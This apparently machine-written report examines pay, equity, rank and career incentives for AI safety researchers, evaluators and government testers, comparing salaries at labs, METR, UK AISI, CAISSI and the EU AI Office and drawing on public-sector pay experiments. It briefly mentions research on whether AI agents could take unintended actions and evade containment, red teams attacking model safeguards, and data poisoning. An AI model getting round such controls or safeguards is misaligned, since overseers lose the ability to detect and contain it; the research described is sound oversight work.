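# Pay, rank and career incentives for AI safety, evaluation and oversight staff

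## The jobs and the incentives employers can offer

AI companies, governments, armed forces and a few nonprofit groups employ people to test, check or restrain AI systems and the organisations that build them. These oversight roles include safety research, evaluation, audit and inspection. People who can do this work can often build AI systems too, so their employers compete for them with the companies they oversee. Pay, rank and career prospects may therefore affect who takes an oversight role, how long they stay, and how freely they report what they find. Few researchers have measured these effects inside AI organisations. Economists have studied similar questions among civil servants, soldiers, auditors and bank staff, and much of the argument about AI relies on comparisons with them.

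### Four kinds of oversight job

Safety researchers at frontier labs work for the developer itself. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that these three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 percent dealt with better ways of using human judgments in training, 24 percent with turning a model's internal numbers into concepts a person can read, and 11 percent with tests for dangerous abilities. The count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished work, so it is only a rough guide to the job today. It still shows that the job mixes oversight in the strict sense with product development that has a safety benefit. Training on human feedback, for example,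 began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful to customers.

Independent evaluators test models from outside the company that develops them. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California. The tasks in an older METR job advert were to design tests that can determine whether a model is dangerous, check them against human performance, run them on current models, and find out how much the results change with different ways of drawing out a model's abilities. More recently, METR has also studied whether AI agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

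Evaluators disagree about whose money they should take. METR accepts access and free computing from AI companies but, according to its *Featured Research* page, takes no payment for assessing their risks. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Apollo Research generally charges its clients a fair market fee. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Donors may therefore fund one evaluator's salary, while the company being tested partly funds the salary of someone doing nearly the same job elsewhere.

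Testers in government institutes do similar technical work as public servants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs a "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to the institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, the team's members build automated attacks on the safeguards around frontier models, look for ways to spot misuse spread over many interactions, and report their findings to the companies and to officials. The institute gets some models before release. It promises recruits freedom to pursue research "without product pressure", a benefit that a lab would find hard to match.

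An officer who tests military AI has a job closer to a test pilot's than to a researcher's. She might check whether software that picks out vehicles in drone footage still works in fog, against camouflage, or when an enemy jams the link. A commander or procurement official then relies on her report to decide whether to field the system. She often holds the post for a few years between other postings. Armed forces generally tie pay to rank and length of service, and promotion boards decide who moves up, so a superior who wants to keep a good tester usually has little power to raise her pay.

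### What employers can offer, and for what purpose

Salary is the simplest incentive and pays employees for current work. Equity means shares in the employer, or options to buy them, and its value depends on how well the company does. Shares usually vest, which means the employee comes to own them after set periods of service. A retention payment is money an employee receives only if they stay for a set time. Unvested shares also reward staying, but a fixed cash payment keeps its value even if the company's next product fails.

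Nonprofits and governments have no shares to offer staff. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, and in a standing invitation to apply, METR (2026) compares its pay with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". Equity, however, can be a large part of what a lab pays. The AISI adds a technical allowance to a civil-service base salary but calculates its pension contribution on the base alone.

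Employers can also offer incentives that have no fixed monetary value. Rank is a person's current grade and whose decisions she can question. A promotion path is her prospect of reaching a higher rank and the rules for doing so. A tester's rank does not determine her promotion path, so she can hold a senior grade in a post that offers no further promotion. The AISI recruits to its red team at levels from junior to principal research scientist, so junior specialists there can see senior technical grades above them. Security of tenure is protection against dismissal, which is important to someone whose job is to deliver unwelcome findings. Later career prospects are how the job affects her chances with her next employer, which may be one of the companies she now tests.

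Employers use these incentives for several purposes, and economists have long warned against treating them as one. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, asked whether firms tie pay to results to motivate people, to keep them, or to sort out who joins, and argued that sorting had received too little attention. Finan, Olken and Pande (2015), in *The Personnel Economics of the State*, similarly divide research on state employees into selection, incentive structures and monitoring. For oversight staff, the aims are to attract people, keep them, have them work on the right things, and keep them independent of those they judge. Independence is a separate aim because an able, loyal and hard-working overseer is still useless if she softens her reports.

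Getting people to work on the right things is also hard. Delaney and colleagues asked which safety topics companies have a business reason to pursue, considering reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product. They found little published work and weak business reasons in three areas: risks from AI systems interacting with each other, deliberately built examples of misbehaving models, and designs meant to be safe from the start. A lab that promotes researchers for results its product teams can use will probably draw them away from such topics, however well it pays.

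An incentive can serve one aim, such as retaining staff, while damaging another, such as getting them to report faults. For example, a tester at a frontier lab who holds unvested shares worth $400,000 (an invented figure) has a strong reason to stay, because she loses them if she leaves. If she finds a fault that would delay a launch, and the delay would cut the share price by a tenth, reporting it costs her $40,000. A cash retention payment of $400,000, due on the same date, would give her just as strong a reason to stay without giving her a stake in the launch, provided the company survives to pay it and cannot dismiss her first.

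Joe Carlsmith discussed this conflict of interest publicly when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. A commenter on his post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), asked why he was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and applied to anyone with influence over trade-offs between safety and sales, especially leaders. He planned to accept the equity for now, partly to donate money and partly for personal reasons such as security and family. He added that if labs stopped giving equity to safety staff without replacing it, safety jobs would lose their appeal for strong researchers who care somewhat about safety and also care about money. Paying the difference in cash would avoid this, but Carlsmith noted that people can be just as reluctant to risk a cash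 salary by making trouble.

### Who accepts an oversight job

Whether an offer succeeds depends on a comparison that economists call the participation condition. A person accepts an oversight job if

*W + m ≥ V*

where *W* is the pay in the oversight role, *m* is the money value she places on its mission, and *V* is the pay of her outside option, the best other job she could take. The value *m* measures her mission motivation: it is the largest pay cut she would accept to do this work in place of an otherwise similar job whose purpose left her cold. Rank, job security and the other incentives can enter *W* at whatever sum she would trade for them.

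Three invented candidates, with all sums in thousands of dollars a year, show how the condition works.

| Candidate | Outside option (*V*) | Value of mission (*m*) | Lowest pay she or he accepts | Offer of 150 | Offer of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 180 | 60 | 120 | accepts | accepts |
| Ben | 250 | 60 | 190 | declines | accepts |
| Chloe | 500 | 100 | 400 | declines | declines |

Raising pay from 150 to 200 attracts Ben. Ana would have come for 150, and Chloe still stays away, although she cares about the mission more than either of them. The payroll rises from 150 to 400, so hiring Ben costs the employer 250, made up of his own 200 and an extra 50 for Ana. Hiring Chloe on the same terms would mean paying all three 400, which would add another 800, twice her own salary. Employers with a single pay scale have to raise everyone's pay to recruit someone with a high outside option,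 which gives them a reason to make exceptions. The AISI, for example, has placed its red-team jobs outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data staff.

Ana's extra 50 may still help retain her, even if it looks wasteful for recruitment. If a lab later offers her 250, she stays at a salary of 200 (200 + 60 = 260) but would have left at 150 (150 + 60 = 210).

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out what the mission is worth to an employer who can see how motivated each worker is. In their model a worker chooses effort *e* at a personal cost of *e*²/2, and her project succeeds with probability *e*. Success brings her a bonus *b* and a private satisfaction *θ*, so her best choice is *e = b + θ*. If her outside option *u* is high, the employer must pay just enough to keep her, which works out as

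*b = √(2(u − w)) − θ*

where *w* is a fixed minimum wage. The outside market sets the level of the bonus, and the worker's motivation comes off it one for one. Her effort is then √(2(*u* − *w*)), which does not depend on *θ* at all. In this case the employer takes the benefit of her motivation as a lower wage bill and gets no extra effort. People who argue that modest pay secures harder-working idealists need a different case, for instance one where the outside option is low and the mission alone moves the worker.

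Besley and Ghatak also tie motivation to the match between worker and employer. A researcher may value safety work highly at one organisation and hardly at all at another whose aims she distrusts. They add that public bodies can lose the commitment of motivated staff when a new government changes their mission. In the table's example, Ana's 60 would then shrink, and the institute would have to make up the loss with salary to keep her.

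Outside offers also rise with talent, and in AI they rise steeply. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that top researchers in frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Its explanation is that a lab can spread one person's better idea over almost a billion users and cannot replace that person with several slightly weaker researchers, so a small edge in ability earns a huge premium. A government institute has no comparable way to earn money from a slightly better test report, so its pay falls furthest behind for the people labs prize most. Institutes can take some comfort from the same reasoning, because Chloe's outside offer of 500 does not prove that she would be twice as good a tester as Ben.

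*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) models who applies for public service and tests the model on health workers in Zambia. In the model, the decision to apply depends partly on the chance of getting the job and the cost of applying, so an employer can attract more applicants without changing salaries. METR, for instance, reduces the cost of applying by paying candidates for work tests and trials.

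The model also helps show when better rewards attract people who care less about the work, which is a common worry. Someone with Ben's outside option of 250 must value the mission at 100 or more to accept a salary of 150, but only at 50 or more to accept 200. So among equally talented people, higher pay does attract some who are less devoted. But someone with Chloe's outside option would need to value the mission at 300 or more to accept 200, so any recruit as talented as she is must be highly committed. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that an employer who picks applicants at random may gain talent but lose devotion when rewards rise, while one who hires only the most talented need not lose devotion. Their result assumes that talent pays better outside public service than in it, which seems a safe assumption for AI.

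### Why current staff cannot show what higher pay would do

Ben's arrival is a selection effect, meaning a change in who applies or stays rather than in how hard the same people work. The two are easy to confuse because both can raise an organisation's output. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44 percent when the Safelite Glass Corporation began paying workers by the piece. Theory predicted that existing workers would produce more and that the firm would also attract more able ones, so the 44 percent figure alone doesn't show how much came from each.

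Surveys of current oversight staff can understate how much pay matters, because they miss people who turned the job down over salary. Everyone working at a salary of 150 has found 150 acceptable. If Ana, who took the job, is asked whether another 50 would have changed her decision, she will truthfully answer no. Another 50 would have changed Ben's decision, but he works elsewhere and isn't surveyed. A manager who hears only from people like Ana may conclude that safety staff do not care about money.

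Comparing well-paid overseers with badly paid ones does not reliably show what higher pay would achieve. Suppose a lab employs Chloe on safety work at 500, an institute employs Ana at 150, and Chloe finds more faults. Paying Ana 500 would not give her Chloe's abilities, so the comparison exaggerates how much a rise would improve the present team's work. But the institute might recruit Chloe if it offered 500, and a study of how Ana responds to a rise would miss that gain. Comparing staff by length of service is misleading for a similar reason, because those who have stayed ten years are disproportionately people with a strong sense of mission or few good offers.

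To isolate selection, a researcher has to vary the offer before people apply and treat all recruits alike afterwards. Ashraf and colleagues advertised one job in two ways, emphasising career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. All recruits trained together for a year and learned of the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work could reasonably be attributed to who had applied and been chosen. An AI institute could run a similar test with two versions of a job advert, but it would have far fewer posts to fill and would need several hiring rounds to get informative results.

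## Pay levels in labs, evaluation bodies and government

Government bodies that test AI pay senior technical staff about half of what AI companies pay in Europe, or less, even before counting company shares. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, pays somewhere in between. The evidence for these gaps is good, but the evidence for their effect on staffing is much weaker.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical roles. It lists salaries of $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most capable models, and $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI. In the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the range was $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000.

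The lab pay range is less reliable than the ranges for the AI Office and AISI. Gardhouse and her colleagues took the AI Office figures from official salary grades and the AISI figures mostly from published pay bands. For the labs, they used pay that employees had reported on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, keeping only the reports from cities such as London, Dublin and Munich. People who report their pay may not be typical, and the lab range covers senior technical experts in general, not safety staff specifically.

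One advert suggests that labs pay safety researchers on much the same scale. In May 2026, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in its Preparedness team, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The researcher would defend models against data poisoning (deliberate corruption of training data), develop tools for interpreting AI reasoning, and track how far AI is automating the company's own research. Labs normally offer equity on top of salary.

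The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, for example in its *Research Engineer- Control Team* advert. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that £145,000, or about $195,000, is the most anyone below the institute's senior leaders can earn.

| Employer and role | Annual pay | Equity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
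| OpenAI, safety researcher | $295,000–$445,000 | Excluded | International Business Times UK |
| Labs' European offices, senior technical staff | $241,000–$422,000, some above $724,000 | Excluded | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| METR, technical staff | $200,000–$340,000 | None to offer | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| CAISSI, technical staff | Up to about $197,000 | None to offer | Federal salary ceiling, explained below |
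| AISI, all technical levels | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | None to offer | AI Security Institute |
| AISI, senior technical staff | $126,000–$175,000 | None to offer | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| EU AI Office, senior technical staff | $52,000–$109,000 | None to offer | Gardhouse and colleagues |

The lowest salary in METR's range is slightly above the highest that AISI advertises, and the lowest in OpenAI's band is $100,000 above AISI's highest. Part of the difference comes from location, since METR and OpenAI recruit in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. Comparing AISI with the labs' European offices is fairer, because many of those offices are in the same city as AISI. The AI Office's figures understate what its staff take home, because EU officials pay an EU tax in place of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels also receive a 16 percent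 expatriation allowance. Counting equity would widen every gap between a lab and a public body.

The proportional pay gap between labs and AISI is larger for policy and legal staff than for senior engineers. Gardhouse and her colleagues put policy jobs at AISI at $49,000 to $74,000 and legal jobs at $58,000 to $101,000. Policy and legal staff in the labs' European offices earned roughly $199,000 to $290,000. A lab pays a policy specialist about four times what AISI pays, compared with about twice as much for a senior engineer. Institutes need policy and legal staff to negotiate access to models and explain to ministers why results matter, though public debate about talent usually concerns engineers.

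### How AISI pays more than the civil service scale

Technical specialists elsewhere in the British civil service earn much less than AISI's researchers. Quinn's *UK Government Faces Tech Talent Crisis Without Pay Reform*, which summarises a report by the think tank UKDayOne, puts median pay at £43,350 for digital, data and technology staff and £48,790 for policy staff. The National Cyber Security Centre advertised for a lead cybersecurity expert at a base salary of £41,935, which the government could have raised to about £60,000 to fill a shortage. Similar private-sector jobs paid £80,000 to £120,000.

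AISI pays above these levels by adding a "technical talent allowance" to each researcher's civil-service base salary. Researchers receive the allowance with the rest of their wages and can spend it as they like. The Control Team advert lists the base salary and allowance for each job level.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
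| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The base salary stops rising at level 6, so promotion from there to level 7 increases only the allowance. At the top, the allowance makes up 53 percent of pay.

The allowance lets AISI pay more for machine-learning skills without changing what the department pays an accountant or press officer of the same grade. But it also makes much of a researcher's pay depend on staying in a technical post. A level 7 researcher who moved to a policy job elsewhere in government would presumably lose the allowance, which is about half her income. This discourages the people who best understand the models from moving into jobs where they would help decide policy on them.

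The split may also reduce her pension. The AI Security Institute promises on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, to contribute 28.97 percent of base salary. But its *Research Scientist, AISI* advert lists a contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97 percent of the full £85,000 salary. The same percentage of the £42,495 base would be only £12,311.

The careers page is probably right that the pension contribution is based on base salary. The research job's advert gives its figure in a standard civil-service sentence, which the institute also used for a job with no technical allowance (£12,926 on a salary of £44,620). Whoever filled in the form for the research job may have entered the full package as the salary. A level 7 candidate should still ask which part of her pay counts towards the pension, because the civil service offers a defined benefit scheme and each year of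 service adds a fixed percentage of that pay to her retirement income. The contribution would be £19,923 on the base salary and £42,007 on the full package, but it does not build up in a personal pot.

According to Quinn, UKDayOne also proposed letting technologists swap employer pension contributions for a higher salary. If AISI paid the full £19,923 contribution at level 7 as salary, cash pay would reach about £165,000, or roughly $222,000. That is still below the $241,000 at the bottom of the labs' European range, but it would help a researcher in her twenties who pays high rent and doesn't plan to stay in government until retirement.

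AISI's managers do not seem to think the present pay scale is good enough. In 2026 they advertised a job working on pay and retention, at a salary of £44,620, less than a third of the top technical package. The advert, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes pay and retention as "top priorities" for the director and the chief technical officer. The person hired would prepare complex pay proposals for senior staff, develop non-standard rewards and deal with officials across government. Pay above the scale evidently has to be negotiated case by case, even though AISI has its own allowance.

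### Federal pay limits at CAISSI

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Its main pay problem is a legal ceiling. Most federal employees receive a basic rate plus a supplement based on local wages, and the law caps the total at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees, which is $197,200 in 2026. CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has its own broad pay bands, which give managers more freedom to set starting salaries but do not raise the ceiling.

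Federal managers can pay more by offering recruitment bonuses, although a second limit applies to total annual pay. They can also apply for "critical position" pay, which can reach the salary of a cabinet secretary, $253,100 in 2026. Congress allows only 800 such positions across the government, and even $253,100 is less than the bottom of OpenAI's pay band.

CAISI has also used direct-hire authority, an exemption that lets an agency skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. This speeds up hiring but does not raise pay. CAISI's advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, issued under this authority, refers to "a severe shortage of candidates" in certain occupations at NIST. That phrase is one of the legal grounds for using the authority, so it does not measure vacancies in the testing team.

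Congress is considering a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the bill would provide $20 million a year. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre's work would cost. In FedScoop's account, the committee discussed the size of the budget rather than the salary ceiling.

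A bigger budget and a higher pay ceiling would have different effects. If the centre spent its entire $10 million budget on salaries at the present ceiling, it could employ about 50 people. With $20 million it could employ about 100, but it still couldn't pay anyone above the ceiling. If it were allowed to pay everyone $445,000 but got no extra money, it could employ only 22. Doubling the budget would therefore help most if many good candidates already find the salary acceptable. If the centre mainly needs a few people who have offers from labs, it also needs an exemption from the ceiling.

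Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the same hearing that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for short periods.

### What the gaps do to staffing

AISI has far more money than CAISSI. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) estimates that CAISSI receives about one-eighth as much as AISI.

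A rough calculation suggests that AISI could afford to pay more. AISI has roughly 100 staff, according to the New York Times. If all of them earned £145,000, salaries would come to £14.5 million, or 22 percent of the annual budget. Doubling those salaries would cost another £14.5 million, plus pensions and payroll tax, which AISI could cover by giving up a good deal of computing time and outside research. The obstacles in London are therefore probably getting permission to pay more and the awkwardness of paying a researcher several times what other officials earn. In Washington, both the pay ceiling and the budget are obstacles.

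The number of vacancies is a poor guide to how much harm low pay does, because a shortage of senior people can leave junior testers without anyone to decide which tests are worth running. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board listed only eight openings, and at least four were invitations to express interest rather than ordinary vacancies. But one of the invitations was for a research director, and the institute's careers page describes two well-known scientists, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, as its former chief scientist and former research director. The institute also had only an interim director in May 2026.

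The EU AI Office pays the least of the employers in the table, but it had 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140. Those 125 include lawyers, economists and operations staff, so the total could hide a serious lack of people able to test a model. An employer that pays badly can also fill its posts with less experienced applicants. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and her colleagues think the office is probably understaffed and underpays, but they also blame slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance hiring among the member states, which higher salaries would not fix.

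CAISSI has had a more troubled year. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff had left, that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that it had no permanent leader after losing two directors within months. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Any of these could lead a scientist to leave even if she was content with her salary, and could also make her value the mission less.

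Salary comparisons also leave out long hours and anxiety. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress. According to Kommersant's Russian summary, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fears about how quickly the technology was advancing had led to low morale and burnout. A Ukrainian summary, Babel's *FT*, adds that the employees were receiving psychological help and that four people had described the effect of the deadlines. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who earn far more, had publicly complained of similar problems, so low pay is unlikely to explain the burnout. Several cases and a handful of unnamed sources do not establish how common it is.

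A former AISI employee told the Financial Times, in Kommersant's account, that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. If so, the motivation that brings people in for modest pay may also wear them out. The participation condition can include this as a cost, *c*, the sum that would make up for the strain of the job. A person then stays if

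*W + m − c ≥ V*

Ana, a hypothetical candidate, turned down a lab job paying 250,000 a year because the institute's job, with a salary of 200,000, was worth 260,000 to her overall. If the strain of months of rushed testing lowers that value to 240,000, the institute's job is worth less to her than the lab's offer, and she leaves.

A pay rise could keep an exhausted tester from leaving, but she would be just as tired and might miss a fault. An institute with £1.45 million to spend could give 100 people a rise of £14,500 each or hire ten more at £145,000. Hiring seems the better remedy for burnout, provided the institute can find ten suitable people and they take work off existing staff. However, extra staff cannot move a release date. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's model Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and a larger team facing the same deadline might run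 more tests rather than work less.

### Two American regulators with higher pay

The US government has twice given a regulator freedom to raise pay after years of staffing problems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, lost more than 1,000 employees between 1998 and 2000, about a third of its staff. In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that turnover among the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners was 15 percent a year, more than twice the rate in comparable government jobs. In January 2002 Congress exempted the SEC from the general federal pay scales so that it could match the federal banking regulators, which already paid more.

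Turnover fell in the following years and the SEC grew, but pay was not the only thing that had changed, so staff may have stayed for other reasons. The collapse in technology shares had reduced hiring at banks and law firms, which left staff with fewer good outside offers. The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom also made the SEC's work more urgent and more prestigious. In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act authorised a budget of $776 million for the next year, including $102.7 million for higher pay and benefits, as well as money for computer systems and at least 200 new staff to oversee auditors.

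Comparing the SEC with an agency whose pay did not rise would remove some of this uncertainty. Suppose, using invented figures, that turnover fell from 15 to 8 percent at the SEC and from 7 to 5 percent among lawyers at another federal agency. The other agency's two-point fall would reflect the weak job market, leaving five of the SEC's seven points for changes particular to the SEC. The comparison still could not separate the effect of the pay rise from those of Enron and the larger budget, which also affected the SEC more than other agencies.

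Higher pay also did little to speed up hiring at the SEC. The agency had difficulty filling posts under the ordinary competitive process, and in 2003 Congress let it recruit accountants, economists and examiners outside that process. CAISI, by contrast, already has direct-hire authority but is still subject to the pay ceiling.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, had more than 700 vacancies in its drug centre alone in late 2016. That December, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which let the agency hire scientific and technical staff for its medical product work outside the usual process and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. A 2022 law extended this power to other parts of the agency. Because the Act allowed faster hiring and higher pay at the same time, it is impossible to tell from later changes in staff numbers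 which one mattered. Drug company fees, which fund many of the agency's reviewers, could also explain any growth.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that, even with higher pay limits, the FDA still had difficulty competing with private salaries for its medical product staff. The higher limits also did not protect staff from job cuts. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's posts. Scientists will consider that risk when they weigh a government offer, whatever the salary.

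The two reforms show that Congress can exempt a technical regulator from the general pay scales, and that a $400,000 salary is conceivable for a federal scientist. They are less useful for predicting how the same power would affect CAISSI. The SEC had about 3,000 employees and recruited from large professions, so a moderate pay rise could sway many lawyers and accountants who were close to joining or leaving. CAISSI needs a few specialists, some of whom have offers of several million dollars, and a rise of $50,000 would make little difference to them.

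### Whether governments have to match lab pay

AISI could hardly exist in its present form if governments had to match the labs' pay. The New York Times reported that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Xander Davies, who heads its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. A researcher who turns down an illustrative $2 million a year for AISI's top salary of $195,000 gives up about $1.8 million a year. By the participation condition, the mission and everything else about the job must be worth at least that much to her.

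Some people give up investments as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who became the institute's chair, sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may reach $900 billion in 2026, although later share issues would have reduced an early investor's gain. Hogarth told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that the choice was "expensive", but the right one.

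These cases show that some good people will work for less than a lab pays. They do not show that enough people will, since they cover only people who accepted. Some recruits described their work as a "tour of duty", and two years at low pay cost them much less than a whole career at low pay would. Others may have saved enough at a lab to afford a few years in public service. A government that relies on such people will recruit from people who are already well off and young people with no family to support. It may miss mid-career engineers who have a good record of finding faults but also have children to support.

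For committed researchers, the strongest competition may come from other oversight bodies. Someone who would give up $100,000 a year in pay to do safety work can do it at METR as well as at AISI. If she values the work at both equally, that preference does nothing to offset the difference in pay between them. AISI's top salary is $195,000, while METR's range is $200,000 to $340,000. AISI can offer closer contact with government and a London location, and METR employs only about 30 people, so it cannot take everyone. Still, a public institute may gain more from narrowing this gap than from trying to match lab pay, because committed researchers already have a reason not to join the labs.

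Matching pay at other public bodies is much cheaper than matching the labs. The UKDayOne report called it "unrealistic" for government to match private salaries, bonuses and perks, but said government still needed a realistic offer. Gardhouse and her colleagues accept that the EU AI Office cannot match the labs, but criticise it for failing to match its peers. If the Commission hired the 100 safety staff that the experts proposed and paid them all at the top of the senior technical range, raising that top from the AI Office's $109,000 to AISI's $175,000 would cost $6.6 million a year. Raising it to the labs' $422,000 would cost $31.3 million a year, and the labs could still add shares.

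## Whether higher pay widens the pool of applicants

An institute that raised its salaries to METR's level would expect to choose from a wider pool of applicants, which could mean more applicants, abler applicants or applicants from more varied backgrounds. Doubling applications from 200 to 400 does little good if the extra 200 all fail the coding test. One extra applicant who has spent ten years finding faults in large software systems could be worth more than all of them. A larger and abler pool can still consist mostly of recent graduates from a few universities.

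The main objection to higher pay is that it might attract the wrong people. This "crowding-out" argument has three premises:

- Good oversight needs mission motivation, because managers cannot see much of a tester's effort.
- Higher pay attracts people who lack this motivation.
- Employers cannot tell those people from committed applicants.

If all this is true, higher pay lowers the quality of the people hired, unless the newcomers are able enough to make up for their weaker commitment. Dal Bó and Finan (2018), in *Institutions, State Capabilities, and Development*, report that Mexican officials planning a rural development programme in 2011 feared that low wages would attract bad candidates and encourage corruption, but also that high wages might attract people who cared only about money.

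### Whether higher pay attracts less committed people

The Mexican government let Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi test whether higher pay attracts more applicants while it was recruiting 350 agents to work in poor and often violent areas and find out what public services each community lacked. As they describe in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2012), they randomly varied the advertised salary, which was 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 recruitment sites and 3,750 at another 41. The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

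Higher pay attracted abler applicants without any sign of weaker motivation. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, applicants at the better-paid sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test, roughly the gap between the 50th and 58th percentiles. They had also earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs, and their public service motivation was 0.09 standard deviations higher.

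Applicants answered the motivation questions while trying to get the job, and those who hoped for 5,000 pesos had slightly more reason to overstate their motivation. The result is therefore stronger evidence that motivation did not fall much than that it rose. The researchers also did not follow the recruits to see who worked best.

The higher salary also made people more likely to accept the government's job offers, which counting applications alone would miss. About 43 percent accepted at the lower wage, and the higher wage raised this by 15 percentage points. Every extra ten kilometres between home and work cut acceptance by 2.7 points at the lower wage, but distance made almost no difference at the higher one.

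The Zambian experiment by Ashraf and colleagues tested career prospects rather than pay. The government was hiring two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities, and the recruitment posters did not mention a salary. Posters in 24 districts advertised the job as a way to "boost your career" and later become a nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other 24 appealed to community service.

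The career posters attracted better-qualified applicants, but not more of them. Health posts averaged 8.7 applicants in the career districts and 10.0 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Applicants in the career districts had better school exam results (24.8 points against 23.3), had passed more science subjects, and more often aimed for a higher position in the health ministry (25 percent against 19 percent). On average they seemed slightly less devoted to their communities, though this difference could also be due to chance. Among the three most skilled candidates at each health post, devotion was about the same in both groups.

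By 2019, only 5 of the original 307 recruits had used the promised career path by applying for higher professional training. The prospect of promotion evidently attracted people who did not pursue it, or had not yet done so. Applicants would probably stop believing an employer that advertised such prospects for years without promoting anyone.

### Why high advertised earnings put off committed people in Uganda

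A third experiment supports the crowding-out argument and suggests that higher pay can even drive committed people away. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting part-time health promoters in Ugandan villages where it had not worked before. Promoters visit households to give health advice and check on pregnant women. They receive no salary but earn a margin on the soap, salt, medicines and other goods they sell. Because their earnings varied widely, BRAC could truthfully describe the same job in very different ways.

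In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) used leaflets to vary what 4,863 potential applicants in 315 villages expected to earn. Some leaflets gave the lowest monthly earnings of existing promoters, 7,000 shillings (about $2). Others gave the average, 30,000, or the highest, 200,000 (about $59). Deserranno reports that higher advertised earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill each vacancy.

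Showing a higher pay figure drew more applicants but discouraged some of the people BRAC most wanted. An earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), compares villages that saw the highest figure with those that saw the lowest. With the highest figure, women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply, while women who had volunteered were 36 percent less likely to apply.

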